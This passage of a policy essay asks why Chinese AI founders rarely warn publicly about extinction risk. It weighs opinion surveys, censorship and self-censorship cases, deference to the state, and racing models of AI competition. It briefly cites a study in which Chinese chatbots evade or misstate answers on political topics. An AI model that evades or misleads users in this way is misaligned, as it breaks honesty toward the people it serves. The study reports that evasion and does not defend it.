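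The surveys support Bai's account fairly well. In the 47-country study, 89 per cent of Chinese respondents said they used AI at least every few months, compared with 53 per cent of Americans, and 82 per cent of Chinese respondents had experienced or seen benefits from it. Across all countries, people who reported benefits were more likely to trust AI. This correlation doesn't show that the benefits caused the trust, because people who trust AI also use it more. Chinese respondents were also familiar with AI's harms, which 51 per cent had experienced or seen, compared with an international average of 43 per cent.

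The effect of remembering rapid modernisation is harder to test. If it mattered most, older Chinese people, who remember the poorer years, should be at least as positive about AI as the young. Edelman found nearly equal trust in AI among Chinese people aged 18 to 34 (88 per cent) and those aged 55 and over (86 per cent). In the United States, the figures were 40 per cent for the younger group and 23 per cent for the older. But South Korea and Singapore also became rich within living memory, and only 49 and 47 per cent of people there said the benefits of AI outweighed the risks. Memory may have some effect, but answers in those two countries were closer to those in the United States than to those in China.

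Culture doesn't explain the ranking of countries very well. A summary in The Straits Times contrasts a Chinese view of AI as part of nature with Western visions of apocalypse. But Nigeria, at 74 per cent, was the only country more positive than China, and Egypt and India ranked just below China. Japan, which shares much of China's philosophical and religious inheritance, was at 41 per cent. Income seems to matter more than tradition, since half of the people in emerging economies thought the benefits outweighed the risks, compared with 38 per cent in advanced ones. But income can't be the whole explanation, because China is well above the average for emerging economies.

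Zilan Qian, who wrote the Asterisk essay, accepts that history matters but draws a gloomier lesson from it. As China modernised, it also closed state factories in the 1990s. More than 24 million workers had lost state-sector jobs by the end of 1999, many of them in the industrial north-east, and they often lost housing, medical care and a whole way of life as well. Officials presented the change as inevitable, and neighbours who prospered blamed those who hadn't.

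The anthropologist Xiang Biao calls the resulting attitude a "last bus" mentality, the fear that anyone who misses the current opportunity will miss everything. Qian sees it in the crowds who shouted English phrases in stadiums around 2000, and in the 250,000 people who paid for basic AI courses in 2023. In 2026 thousands queued outside technology companies to have engineers install an AI agent called OpenClaw on their phones. Someone in one of these queues may be excited, frightened or both, but would probably tell a pollster in any case that AI is beneficial.

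An Edelman survey that asked whether generative AI would leave people like the respondents behind or bring them real advantages counts somewhat against Qian. Among the poorest quarter, 36 per cent of Chinese respondents expected to be left behind, compared with 65 per cent of Americans. But people who have just started using AI to avoid being left behind might well say they don't expect to be. A better test would compare the north-east with the Pearl River Delta in the south, where the same reforms brought factories and jobs. If memories of the layoffs shape attitudes, people in the two regions should give different reasons for using AI even if they use it equally often.

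Whether the history left people hopeful or afraid, it would give them a reason to keep up with AI, not to ask for a slowdown. This is perhaps the best version of the cultural explanation, but it doesn't easily account for Andrew Yao and the other Chinese scientists who share that history and still warn about AI risk.

### Whether public optimism explains the founders

Company leaders' views on AI risk can differ from public opinion in their country. In France, Arthur Mensch dismisses the risk of extinction from AI, but no more than a third of people think AI's benefits outweigh its risks. In 2023, Jensen Huang and Satya Nadella said they weren't worried, while 70 per cent of American voters endorsed the extinction statement.

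Public opinion could still affect how often founders have to address AI risk. On a seven-point scale, Chinese respondents rated the adequacy of current AI safeguards at 5.2, while Americans rated it at 3.4. American company heads face customers, reporters and legislators who want to know what could go wrong, whereas the Chinese public mostly thinks the risks have been dealt with. The journalist and investors who questioned Liang Wenfeng never raised the subject.

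The students' views may be more informative than the general public's, because founders and researchers come from universities like theirs. If six company founders were drawn at random from the students in Corvino and Li's survey, there would be about a one in three chance that none of them was worried about a threat to humanity. Real founders aren't a random sample, and people who set out to build AGI have presumably thought about it more than most students. Still, if founders weren't hiding their views, it would not be very surprising for all six to be quiet about the risk.

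State messaging may shape the views of both the public and the founders. An article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, contrasts China's 2017 AI plan, which describes AI as part of a national revival, with American and European documents that begin with threats to people's rights. The Star reports that some Chinese parents let their children use AI toys because they believe the government would not allow harmful ones. Officials have also censored some online discussion of driverless car crashes, so people may hear less about failures.

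Chinese and American opinion hasn't always differed as this account, or a deep cultural one, would predict. In 2022, five years after the plan, Chinese and American respondents to the Melbourne surveys had the same average score for worry about AI, 2.6. By late 2024 the Chinese score had fallen to 2.4 and the American score had risen to 3.0, so Americans accounted for most of the change. But in 2022 Americans already had a much less favourable view than Chinese respondents of whether AI's benefits outweighed its risks, so only part of the national gap is new.

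All of these surveys of Chinese opinion predate Xi Jinping's July 2026 speech, in which he talked publicly about AI and loss of control, so they can't show whether people take their views of AI mainly from the state or from their own experience. Surveys taken after the speech would be a better test. Worry about loss of control should have risen since then if people mainly follow the state, even among those who still like their chatbots, but should have changed little if they rely on their own experience.

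### Samples, guarded answers and translation

The Chinese samples overrepresent educated, urban people. In the 47-country study, 76 per cent of Chinese respondents had a university degree. They were also more urban than the population, and only 10 per cent were over 65, compared with a target of 17 per cent. Gillespie and colleagues found that the differences between countries remained after accounting for age and education. That check didn't cover the difference between city and countryside, and no adjustment can recover the opinions of people who never join online panels. This bias matters less for a comparison with founders, who are urban and highly educated, than for a claim about China as a whole.

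People may also give guarded answers if they fear that officials could see them. Corvino and Li kept responses anonymous but collected students' WeChat IDs to pay them, so a cautious student might have wondered who would see both the answers and the IDs. Students most strongly supported government regulation and cooperation with the United States, both of which are official positions; 61 per cent considered such cooperation necessary for safe AI. But they also ranked surveillance as the top AI risk, an answer that seems unlikely to please the authorities.

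Pollsters can be guarded too. Edelman asked people in the other four countries whether they trusted government leaders to tell the truth about generative AI, but did not ask this in China. It did ask about chief executives, whom 83 per cent of Chinese respondents and 27 per cent of Americans trusted to do so. If those answers are honest, a Chinese founder who warned about AI would find the public much more receptive than Altman does.

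Translation creates a less obvious problem. The Melbourne team had one translator translate the questions into each language and another translate them back, which catches errors but not differences in what a word brings to mind. One person asked about "risk" (*fengxian*, 风险) may think of losing a job, and another of losing control of AI. Because *anquan* means both safety and security, a Chinese respondent who endorses it may have security in mind as much as safety. Corvino and Li found that "transformative AI" had no natural literal translation and used "frontier AI" instead, although the first term refers to AI's effect on society and the second to how advanced it is.

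### Asking indirectly

A list experiment can measure an opinion without revealing who holds it. Researchers divide respondents at random into two groups. People in the first group see four harmless statements, such as "I use a chatbot every week", and say only how many they agree with. People in the second see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "The government is letting AI develop too fast". If the first group's average were 2.0 and the second's 2.3, about 30 per cent of people would agree with the sensitive statement, but nobody could tell which people they were.

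A third group would answer the sensitive question directly. If only 17 per cent agreed, the 13-point difference would be an estimate of how many people hide their opinion. Running the same experiment in the United States would show how much of this concealment was specific to China.

The method needs a lot of people because the answers to the harmless statements add noise. With 500 people in each list group, the margin of error would be roughly 12 percentage points, compared with about 3 for an ordinary poll of 1,000. Reducing it to 5 would take around 6,000 people. The choice of statement matters too. Telling a pollster that AI could escape human control may carry little danger, since Xi has said much the same.

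There are too few founders for a list experiment, but their companies employ thousands of people. Researchers could run one among staff at Chinese and American developers, including the statement "I worry more about AI than I would say at work". If a much larger share of staff in China agreed, that would support the idea that people there keep quiet out of fear. A small share would be harder to interpret, because the most frightened employees might not trust the list to hide their answers.

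## What happens to people who criticise technology in China

Chinese founders who worry about AI could have good reasons to keep quiet. The authorities have silenced professors, commentators and business leaders who criticised official decisions, and censors have removed articles about AI itself. But there is no publicly known case of the authorities punishing someone for warning that advanced AI could escape control or kill large numbers of people.

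### The best-known cases

People who argue that fear keeps Chinese AI leaders quiet usually start with Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba. In a speech in Shanghai in October 2020, he criticised China's financial regulators for banking rules that he thought held back innovation, which is nearly the opposite of a warning about technology. Within days, the authorities stopped the stock market debut of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate. Yaqiu Wang, a human rights researcher, writes that Ma disappeared from public view for five years. That is slightly too strong, since he spoke to teachers by video in January 2021, but he kept a very low profile until Xi Jinping met private entrepreneurs in February 2025.

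Lao Dongyan, the Tsinghua law professor, has criticised surveillance technology for years. In 2019 she objected to facial recognition in Beijing's subway. In May 2022 censors deleted her post on Weibo, China's main microblogging site, about blanket surveillance during the pandemic. Two days later she posted again, calling for laws to limit such surveillance, according to FORUM-ASIA, a network of human rights groups. That September, a month before a party congress, all the posts vanished from her account, which had more than 400,000 followers. Stella Chen of the South China Morning Post wrote that it was unclear how or why this had happened.

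The China Media Project reported that Weibo banned Lao's account on 7 August 2024 because she had defended her criticism of the planned national internet ID. A year later she was posting there again, and censors deleted her short essay about an unnamed force "dragging nearly everyone down". China Digital Times' *CDT 2025 Year-End Roundup* (2026), a selection from the site's archive of censored Chinese writing, includes the essay and still describes her as a Tsinghua professor. Lao has repeatedly lost access to her readers, and state media have attacked her, but she seems to have kept her job.

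The AI company Manus moved its office from Beijing to Singapore in July 2025, and in December Meta announced that it was buying the company for $2 billion. Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) reports that in March 2026 China's economic planning commission summoned the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to Beijing, questioned them about foreign investment rules and told them they could not leave the country. Fortune (2026) notes that Beijing routinely imposes such travel bars on people it may investigate. The reported questions did not concern either founder's public statements.

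Censors have also removed writing about AI. Wang lists removed articles that urged the government to allow foreign AI tools, that asked whether China was becoming an "AI island" cut off from the rest of the world, and that warned of falling quality in creative work. The "AI island" complaint is that Chinese people have too little access to AI, so censors who delete it are probably protecting government policy more than the technology. The articles on creative work come closer to criticising AI itself.

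The Star reports that posts about crashes involving self-driving cars have also disappeared. Neither The Star nor Wang says when these deletions happened or how many there were, so they are harder to assess than Lao's case. State media have compared worries about taxi drivers' jobs to the Luddite movement, in which English workers smashed textile machines.

### Wang's argument

Wang uses several of these cases to explain why China's debate about AI is so quiet. Her first premise is that the state decides what AI is for. Once the leadership calls a technology strategic, it uses subsidies, procurement and state-backed finance to push local governments, companies, banks and research institutions in the same direction. Experts may advise and citizens may complain online, but they can't organise independent pressure. Wang argued in an earlier paper, *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection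 of Rights* (2026), that China's proposals for global governance also give limited attention to anyone outside government.

Wang's second premise is that the state has suppressed the organisations that might press it to change course. Since Xi took power in 2012, the government has crushed independent nongovernmental organisations, imprisoned human rights lawyers and silenced labour activists. People still complain about fraud, bad products and lost jobs, but they have no independent unions, digital rights groups or public-interest lawyers to take up their complaints. Wang adds that AI surveillance makes organising harder still, because the state can watch activists as they find one another, communicate and act together.

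Yaqiu Wang's last premise is that founders have seen what happened to Ma and Manus and learned to talk only about their products. Her example is Wang Xingxing, the head of the robot maker Unitree. Whenever interviewers ask why he builds humanoid robots, he answers that it makes money. Yaqiu Wang concludes that the silence doesn't mean consent, and that American negotiators shouldn't assume everyone in China shares Beijing's priorities.

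The premise about independent groups is well supported, and more evidence has appeared since she published the essay in June 2026. That October, *Keeping China's Labor Misery Off the Record* (Haime, 2026) described a wave of labour arrests and the closure of outlets and social media accounts that covered workers' problems. Feng Rui, a citizen journalist known as Xiao Wu, went missing on 14 September. The group Human Rights in China (HRIC) cites reports that Guangzhou police are holding Feng on suspicion of "picking quarrels and provoking trouble". Its sources link the detention to a review of labour rights incidents in 2025, but the police had made no announcement.

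But the American groups Wang has in mind campaign mostly about surveillance, jobs, data centres and chatbots that harm children. If similar groups could work freely in China, founders would have to talk much more about those problems, though not necessarily about extinction.

On extinction risk, the more relevant American groups are nonprofits such as the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute, which wrote the statements that executives and scientists signed. In 2023 Altman only had to add his name to a text that someone else had drafted and hundreds of others supported. China has no independent campaign of this kind. Concordia AI comes closest, but it is a consultancy that works with the laboratories, and it has less reason to embarrass them. Without such a campaign, it would be harder for Chinese founders to speak out even if they didn't fear the police, because they would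 be speaking first and alone instead of signing a shared statement.

The premise about founders is weaker. Entrepreneurs can learn from Ma's experience not to attack regulators, and from the Manus case not to sell a strategic company to an American rival. A founder could follow both lessons and still say that AI may become hard to control. Some founders may have concluded more broadly that it is safest not to stand out at all, and Wang says that disappearances of business executives have increased under Xi. But a robot maker who says he is in it for the money may be stating his real motive rather than trying to avoid attention.

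### Criticism the authorities tolerate

Wang accepts that officials tolerate some criticism of AI, especially about scams and lost jobs. They have even sided with workers. In a December 2025 arbitration case in Beijing, a technology company had dismissed an employee because AI could do the job. The company argued that automation was a "material change" in the circumstances under which they had signed the contract. The arbitrator replied that such a change has to be unforeseeable, like a natural disaster or a new government policy, whereas the company had chosen to adopt AI. Stephen G. reports in *China on AI Job Loss* that the company had to pay 791,815 yuan (about US$114,000). Wang mentions a similar court ruling.

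The State Council went further on 23 October 2026, issuing guidelines that told local governments to "exercise prudence" over the scope, intensity and pace of AI deployment in industries that employ many people. *China's AI Jobs Problem* (Farquharson, 2026) considers such a clear call to slow adoption new for a body of that rank. It also describes Chinese economists warning that AI could deepen the country's economic imbalances. A founder who asked for slower adoption in factories could now cite the State Council, although the guidelines still favour spreading AI and concern its use, not the development of more powerful models.

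Ordinary people complain as well. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese make sense of the AI future* cites a Tencent Research Institute survey of more than 3,000 internet users, in which nearly 80 per cent feared AI would devalue their skills. Jokes about being replaced by AI have spread widely online. The article argues that AI politics looks different in China partly because of censorship, but also because a larger share of Chinese workers do physical jobs that chatbots can't yet take.

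People in China can fairly safely say that AI may eliminate jobs, but they take a much greater risk if they report which companies are cutting jobs or help the workers organise. A financial journalist in Beijing, whom Lingua Sinica's *The Economic Downturn and China’s Silent Press* calls Li Xi, said that his publication had marked layoffs and unemployment as subjects demanding "caution" in 2025.

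State media have also carried warnings of extinction. On 10 September 2026 Guangming Online, a state news site, ran a Global Times report that three Anthropic researchers feared AI could destroy humanity within the decade. The headline called this a "doomsday warning". Cowhig (2026) translated the report in *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*. Relaying an American's fear is less risky for an editor than publishing a Chinese person's, but Chinese scientists have given similar warnings under their own names for years.

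Chen Deli of DeepSeek predicted social upheaval at a state forum and faced no known consequence, although predictions of unrest might be expected to cause more trouble than predictions of extinction. *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), a Straits Times column about Beijing's fears, describes the more immediate nightmare there as people using AI to tear society apart.

| What someone said or did | What followed |
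|---|---|
| Jack Ma criticised financial regulators, 2020 | regulators stopped Ant's listing; Ma withdrew from public life |
| Lao Dongyan criticised surveillance and internet IDs, 2019–2024 | deletions, an account ban, attacks in state media |
| Writers asked whether China was becoming an "AI island" | censors removed articles |
| Feng Rui worked on a review of labour disputes, 2026 | reported detention |
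| Andrew Yao said AI could eliminate humanity, 2024 | no known penalty |
| Chen Deli warned of upheaval and threats to human safety, 2025 | no known penalty |
| Zhang Peng of Zhipu signed a call to prohibit superintelligence, 2025 | no known penalty |

The people who were penalised had challenged a regulator or a policy, or had gathered evidence that others could use to challenge one. The warnings about AI did not blame any Chinese official. Someone who said that Beijing's AI plan was endangering humanity would be warning about AI and challenging a policy at the same time, and there is no good example of a prominent person trying this.

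### What deletion records and media studies can show

China Digital Times (CDT) keeps the most useful record of what censors remove. Its editors save articles from Chinese platforms and list those that later disappear. They added 425 items between mid-December 2024 and 10 December 2025. The main topics in *CDT's “404 Deleted Content Archive” Summary for December 2025, Part One* (2026) included a dispute with Japan, officials asking women about their menstrual cycles, and rising insurance premiums, but none was about dangerous AI.

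September 2026 is a better test, because people in China were hearing a lot about AI and extinction that month. The archive gained 31 articles, according to *Deleted articles added to China Digital Times' 404 archive in September 2026* (2026), a review by the anoni.net community. The Chinese edition, *中國數字時代 404 文庫 2026 年 9 月收錄的被刪文章* (2026), describes subjects including a missing woman, a knife attack and a company that pushed out new employees. One deleted article, which an editor considered mild, discussed Beijing's new rules for drones. The review does not mention AI risk. China Digital Times' *【404文库】中国数字时代2026年11月404文章统计* (2026) lists the main topics for November, including a person sentenced after demanding unpaid wages, someone detained by police from another province and the suicide of an associate professor at Yan'an University.

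The archive isn't proof that censors leave AI warnings alone. It holds a small fraction of what disappears each day, and China Digital Times says its editors watch accounts that censors often target. Those accounts are more likely to belong to legal commentators and essayists than to AI engineers. The archive also dates articles by when the site posted them, so an item listed in September may have disappeared earlier. And it can't include any warnings that people were too cautious to write.

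A leaked dataset shows some of what the monitors look for. A researcher found it on an unsecured server linked to Baidu, though nobody has confirmed who made it. It contains instructions for a language model to sort articles into 38 categories for public opinion monitoring. According to China Digital Times' *Database Points to China’s Growing Use of A.I. for Online Surveillance* (2025), three have the highest priority: military information, social developments and current affairs. An article on AI and unemployment could easily fall under social developments, but one on whether a future system might deceive its developers probably wouldn't.

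Researchers have also tested Chinese chatbots, whose answers reflect what developers think regulators will object to. A study in *PNAS Nexus* put more than 100 questions about politics and society to models including DeepSeek and Zhipu's ChatGLM, and compared their answers with those of foreign models. The Chinese models were most evasive about Taiwan, ethnic minorities and democracy activists, according to tportal's *Kineski AI chatbotovi izbjegavaju politička pitanja, mijenjaju temu ili ponavljaju službene stavove*. About 8 per cent of ChatGLM's answers were inaccurate, and up to 22 per cent of DeepSeek's. The researchers caution that differences in training data may account for some of this. The experiment could easily be repeated with two questions about AI: whether it could cause human extinction, and whether China should slow its development. If the models answered the first freely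 but evaded the second, that would suggest developers are more worried about criticism of policy than about discussion of AI risk.

The evidence on news coverage is thin. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, cites a 2024 content analysis of Chinese state-aligned media in which Van Noort found a steady emphasis on national pride and optimism and almost no discussion of risk. Such coverage may help explain why readers feel relaxed about AI, but the analysis predates Xi's speech on loss of control and the Guangming Online report. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compares how outlets in six countries cover AI risks, but not China.

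### Censorship, caution and deference

Direct censorship, which stops a particular statement, usually leaves a trace, such as a dead link or a suspended account. There are almost no such traces for warnings about frontier AI risk, which counts against direct censorship as the explanation for Chinese AI leaders saying less. But control before publication might not leave a trace. Beijing has reportedly told DeepSeek to get approval before dealing with the media, and if an official refused permission for an interview about AI risk, outsiders would not know.

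People censor themselves when they can't tell where the limits are. China Digital Times writes that a few years ago internet users could often guess which views would get them into trouble. By 2025 that knowledge was much less useful, because censors were acting against anything that might set off a discussion they couldn't control.

Even loyal commentators misjudge what they are allowed to say. Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Global Times, stopped posting in late July 2024 after publishing an article on the party's latest economic resolution. Global Voices' *China's top nationalist influencer Hu Xijin silenced for over a month* (2024) reports that analysts thought he had strayed from the party line by stressing the private sector. In September 2025 several platforms banned Hu Chenfeng, an unrelated influencer, during an official campaign against "malicious negativity". He had been calling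 good things "Apple" and shoddy ones "Android". Index on Censorship says the ban was a surprise because his recent videos had been much less political.

The rules do little to reduce the uncertainty. The anoni.net review found nothing in China's 2020 regulation on online content that requires platforms to notify an author or lets the author object. A draft revision of a separate regulation would require platforms to handle appeals, but the reviewers had found no final version by 8 November 2026.

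A campaign against negativity could especially discourage people from predicting human extinction. No known rule forbids or protects such predictions, and Xi's known remarks are about loss of control, not extinction. This caution could explain why the warnings that do appear are mild, but it explains less well why people in the industry report so little private discussion of catastrophe.

Founders can defer to the state without fearing it. Yaqiu Wang quotes the technology writer Afra Wang as saying, "The companies build. The state then decides what it has been built for." A founder who believed this would leave questions about humanity's future to officials even if speech were completely free.

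In Yaqiu Wang's account, founders learned deference by watching others suffer, so it is hard to separate from caution. The two should be easier to tell apart when founders move or speak abroad. A cautious founder who settled in Singapore or California, with no family or business left in China, should become more outspoken, while one who sincerely thought these questions belonged to governments should sound about the same. The Manus founders had moved to Singapore, but they still had Chinese staff and technology and, as it turned out, could still be summoned to Beijing.

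### Pressure to speak and to keep quiet in the West

The heads of American AI companies face organised pressure to talk about the harm AI might do. Unions and digital rights groups campaign against their products, and parents have sued over chatbots that they say contributed to their children's suicides. Companies that sell shares to the public must tell investors about the main risks, and investors can sue them for leaving out something important. That gave Anthropic a legal reason, as well as a moral one, to mention "existential" dangers in its prospectus.

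American chief executives also face pressure from their employees. Many employees signed the July 2026 request to pace the industry, so a chief executive who dismissed the danger would be contradicting what staff had said publicly. But companies have also tried to stop employees from criticising them. Until 2024, OpenAI had departing employees sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped the practice after journalists exposed it.

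Some Western campaigners, such as AlgorithmWatch in Europe, consider talk of extinction a distraction, so an executive there may win more approval by avoiding the subject. In the United States, a company that wants government contracts has to consider that President Trump dismisses such fears. These pressures may discourage speech, but the risk is mostly of losing customers, contracts and goodwill.

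Americans and Chinese companies can also challenge the US government in court. HRIC reports that Alibaba has sued the Pentagon for listing it as a Chinese military company. None of the documented Chinese cases involves a founder suing a regulator over a punishment for speech.

Zhipu and MiniMax have listed in Hong Kong, where a company's prospectus must describe its main risks. Comparing their prospectuses with Anthropic's would show what Chinese developers say about dangerous AI when the law requires them to discuss risk and saying too little could cost them money.

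## Whether being behind explains the silence

A founder who has nothing to fear from the authorities may still have a commercial reason to keep quiet about AI risk. The simplest version of this catch-up argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The developer is behind its main rivals.
2. Public warnings from its leader make a slowdown or strict rules more likely.
3. A slowdown or strict rules would fix the ranking, so the companies in front would stay there.
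4. The developer therefore gains by saying nothing.

The argument applies even to a founder who privately expects a disaster. A different explanation, easily confused with this one, is that Chinese founders sincerely think the danger is far off or will reach the Americans first, and so have little worry to hide.

### How far behind Chinese companies are

Some of China's leading developers have said they are behind. At the Beijing summit of January 2026, Tang Jie of Zhipu said releasing open models had made Chinese companies feel good, but that the gap with the United States "might still be widening". The moderator asked how likely it was that the world's most advanced AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Lin Junyang, the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, called this a dangerous question and answered 20 per cent, which he considered very optimistic. He thought the United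 States had ten to a hundred times as much computing power, and said Alibaba used most of its own just to serve customers.

Yao Shunyu of Tencent, who used to work at OpenAI, thought the chance was "quite high", according to ChinaTalk's translation. Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026) doesn't mention his optimism and reported that people from all three companies saw little chance of catching up. It also cited an analyst who suspected the speakers of lobbying Beijing to let them buy Nvidia's H200 chips. If so, they had a reason to exaggerate the gap.

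Chi Zhang of Alibaba's cloud business had the opposite incentive when he said in mid-2026 that China's best models were only "100 days behind" in ability. Zhang, who runs the unit that serves the finance industry, was speaking at a summit hosted by Hong Kong's stock exchange. The figure comes from Shen (2026), *China leads US in everyday AI apps but firms are overvalued*, an article in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns.

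Independent estimates mostly put the gap at more than 100 days. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. The News International's *US China AI gap hits near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026) reports that the best American model led by just 2.7 per cent in test scores in March 2026, but a small difference in scores can take months to make up.

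By late November the gap seemed to be growing again. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, in Tom's Hardware, put it at up to nine months. The United States had made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips elsewhere in Asia, and American developers had made their models harder to copy. On one widely used index, the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. The index had recently changed its methods in ways that took some points off Chinese models' scores, so not all of that difference was new.

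The gap in computing power is much larger. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site has the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips and projects 141,000 by early 2028. The shortage is of chips, not electricity. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that Nvidia's latest chips do about 2.5 times as much work with the same power, and that Epoch AI doesn't expect the gap to close this decade.

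Chinese companies stay within months of the Americans partly by learning from them. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate that leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, which by itself should put them about 13 months ahead. Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, closes about half of that gap. Chinese developers can also wait for training data to become cheaper and copy methods that others have shown to work. A slowdown at the leading companies would leave the others with less to copy, which matters for the catch-up argument.

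### A model of racing teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of how competition can make AI developers careless. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works properly. If it doesn't, there is a disaster.

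For example, a team with a capability of 0.9 and a safety level of 0.6 scores 0.3. It loses to a team with a capability of 0.7 and a safety level of 0.3, which scores 0.4. The less capable team builds the AI first, and that AI has a 70 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

Each team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. The value it places on a rival's safe victory depends on what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. At an enmity of 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster, and at 0 the team doesn't care who wins. Armstrong and colleagues then look for an equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing only its own safety level.

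Capabilities are random numbers between 0 and a maximum. A high maximum means that skill matters a lot and that skimping on safety gains a team little. With a maximum of 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% |
| only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% |
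| everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% |

Extra rivals usually raise the risk, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when more teams are in the race.

Information about capability also raises the risk, which Armstrong and colleagues found surprising. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks. When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but it takes fewer precautions the closer its nearest rival is. At an enmity of 1, its safety level equals its lead, so a lead of 0.2 means an 80 per cent chance of disaster.

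Teams in this model can't warn the public, lobby a government or persuade a rival to stop, and there are no regulators to respond. The model can therefore explain why a company that is behind might cut corners, but not why it would keep quiet, since a real company could skimp on testing and still warn publicly about AI risk.

In the laboratory race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants' position and their opponent's earlier choices affected whether they chose unsafe development. Their general willingness to take risks didn't predict this choice, and neither did a higher maximum risk. This supports the idea that fear of falling behind makes people less careful, but the experiment has the same limit, because it measured what people did and not what they said about the danger.

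### What a slowdown would do to a follower

An example with invented numbers can add what the racing model leaves out. Suppose two companies are racing to build AGI and the leader has a 70 per cent chance of winning.

| | Leader wins | Follower wins |
|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 70% | 30% |
| Slowdown binding both | 85% | 15% |
| Slowdown binding only the leader | 50% | 50% |

A slowdown that binds both companies hurts the follower here because fewer experiments mean fewer surprises that could put the follower ahead. The catch-up argument is about this kind of slowdown. If a warning makes it 10 percentage points more likely, the follower's chance of winning falls by 1.5 points.

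But the follower gains if only the leader has to slow down. A warning that makes that outcome 10 points more likely raises the follower's chance by 2 points. If the follower can't tell which kind of slowdown its warning would cause, it should still speak up if the chance that only the leader would be bound is at least 43 per cent. So, contrary to the simple argument, a company that is behind can have a selfish reason to warn loudly, provided it calls for only the leader to stop.

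The gain may be smaller than the table suggests. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a follower that is six months behind and initially gets 81 per cent of its progress from the leader's ideas and methods. If the leader halts, the follower needs twelve months to catch up, because there is less left to copy as it gets closer. With as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months. ChinaTalk similarly expects that limits on American companies' computing power would shrink their lead but probably not eliminate it. If a slowdown that bound only the leader raised the follower's chance to 35 per cent instead of 50, the follower would need to be at least 75 per cent sure that the slowdown wouldn't bind it too.

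The example so far also leaves out the risk of disaster. Suppose the winner causes a disaster 20 per cent of the time without a slowdown and 5 per cent of the time if both companies slow down. A follower that cares only about winning would still prefer to race. But one that considers the leader's safe victory at least 40 per cent as good as its own would be better off if both companies were bound to slow down, even though its chance of winning would halve. Whether silence benefits the founder therefore depends on how dangerous he thinks the race is and how much he minds losing it.

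*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reaches the related conclusion that a country that is behind is harder to persuade to accept a moratorium, even if it believes everything the leading country says about the danger. In the paper's model, a moratorium removes the risk of catastrophe but doesn't change either side's chance of winning. A country agrees to one only if a catastrophe would be bad enough to outweigh what it could gain by racing while the other paused. The more likely a country is to lose, the worse the catastrophe has to be before it will agree.

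Chinese founders have some reason to think an American slowdown would be designed to keep them behind. Amodei has written that part of slowing down is keeping the democracies' lead over autocracies "as large as possible". Qian quotes this line in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* and recalls asking people in Washington how large the lead would have to be before they felt comfortable slowing down, and getting no clear answer from anyone.

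A fourth possible outcome is that a slowdown slows only the follower. A Chinese founder who warns about AI risk at home is speaking mainly to Chinese regulators, who can delay his products but not Anthropic's. This may be the most realistic danger for him, and it makes silence at home look sensible.

If founders were calculating this carefully, though, they would have a reason to tell foreign audiences that American companies should slow down. They don't do this in their best-documented statements. They may expect nobody to listen, or expect the reply that China should slow down as well. They also may not have thought about it this way at all.

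### Chan's argument about distant danger

Chan's explanation requires no such calculation. American AI leaders think recursive self-improvement may soon speed up AI progress so much that people lose control of it. Chinese companies are also working on recursive self-improvement, but they have less computing power and are progressing more slowly, so they believe this takeoff is still technologically a long way off. Chinese policymakers seem to agree, and focus on supply chains and spreading AI through the economy. Chan asks why people who don't expect a crisis soon would agree to slow down for one.

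A shortage of chips gives Chinese AI leaders good reason to think their own models won't take off soon, but it's a poor reason to feel safe, because an American system that escaped control could harm people in China too. Chan's account therefore explains their silence only if they also believe either that takeoff is distant for the Americans as well or that the Americans will handle it. The executive who told the *Financial Times* that whoever reaches AGI first must answer the ethical questions seemed to hold something like the second belief.

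Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a blog post from November 2025, infers from China's strategy that China doesn't expect superintelligence. It describes a plan to stay a year or two behind in models while putting AI into factories, robots and weapons faster than the United States does. It argues that anyone who expected superintelligence would be less relaxed about such a lag. But a company that can't buy enough chips may have no choice about being behind. Zhipu is behind even though Tang expects superintelligence soon.

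Chan's account fits some founders better than others. Liang Wenfeng expects gradual change, which would give people time to react, while Tang thinks superintelligence is near and has raised the problem of oversight. These examples fit the idea that beliefs about timing affect what founders say. Huang Tiejun warned early about an AGI he thought was distant, which suggests that the pattern is weaker among scientists.

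Insiders report that catastrophe rarely comes up in private. These reports also support Chan's view over the catch-up argument, since a founder who kept quiet in public only to protect his company's position could still discuss it with colleagues.

### Western companies that are behind

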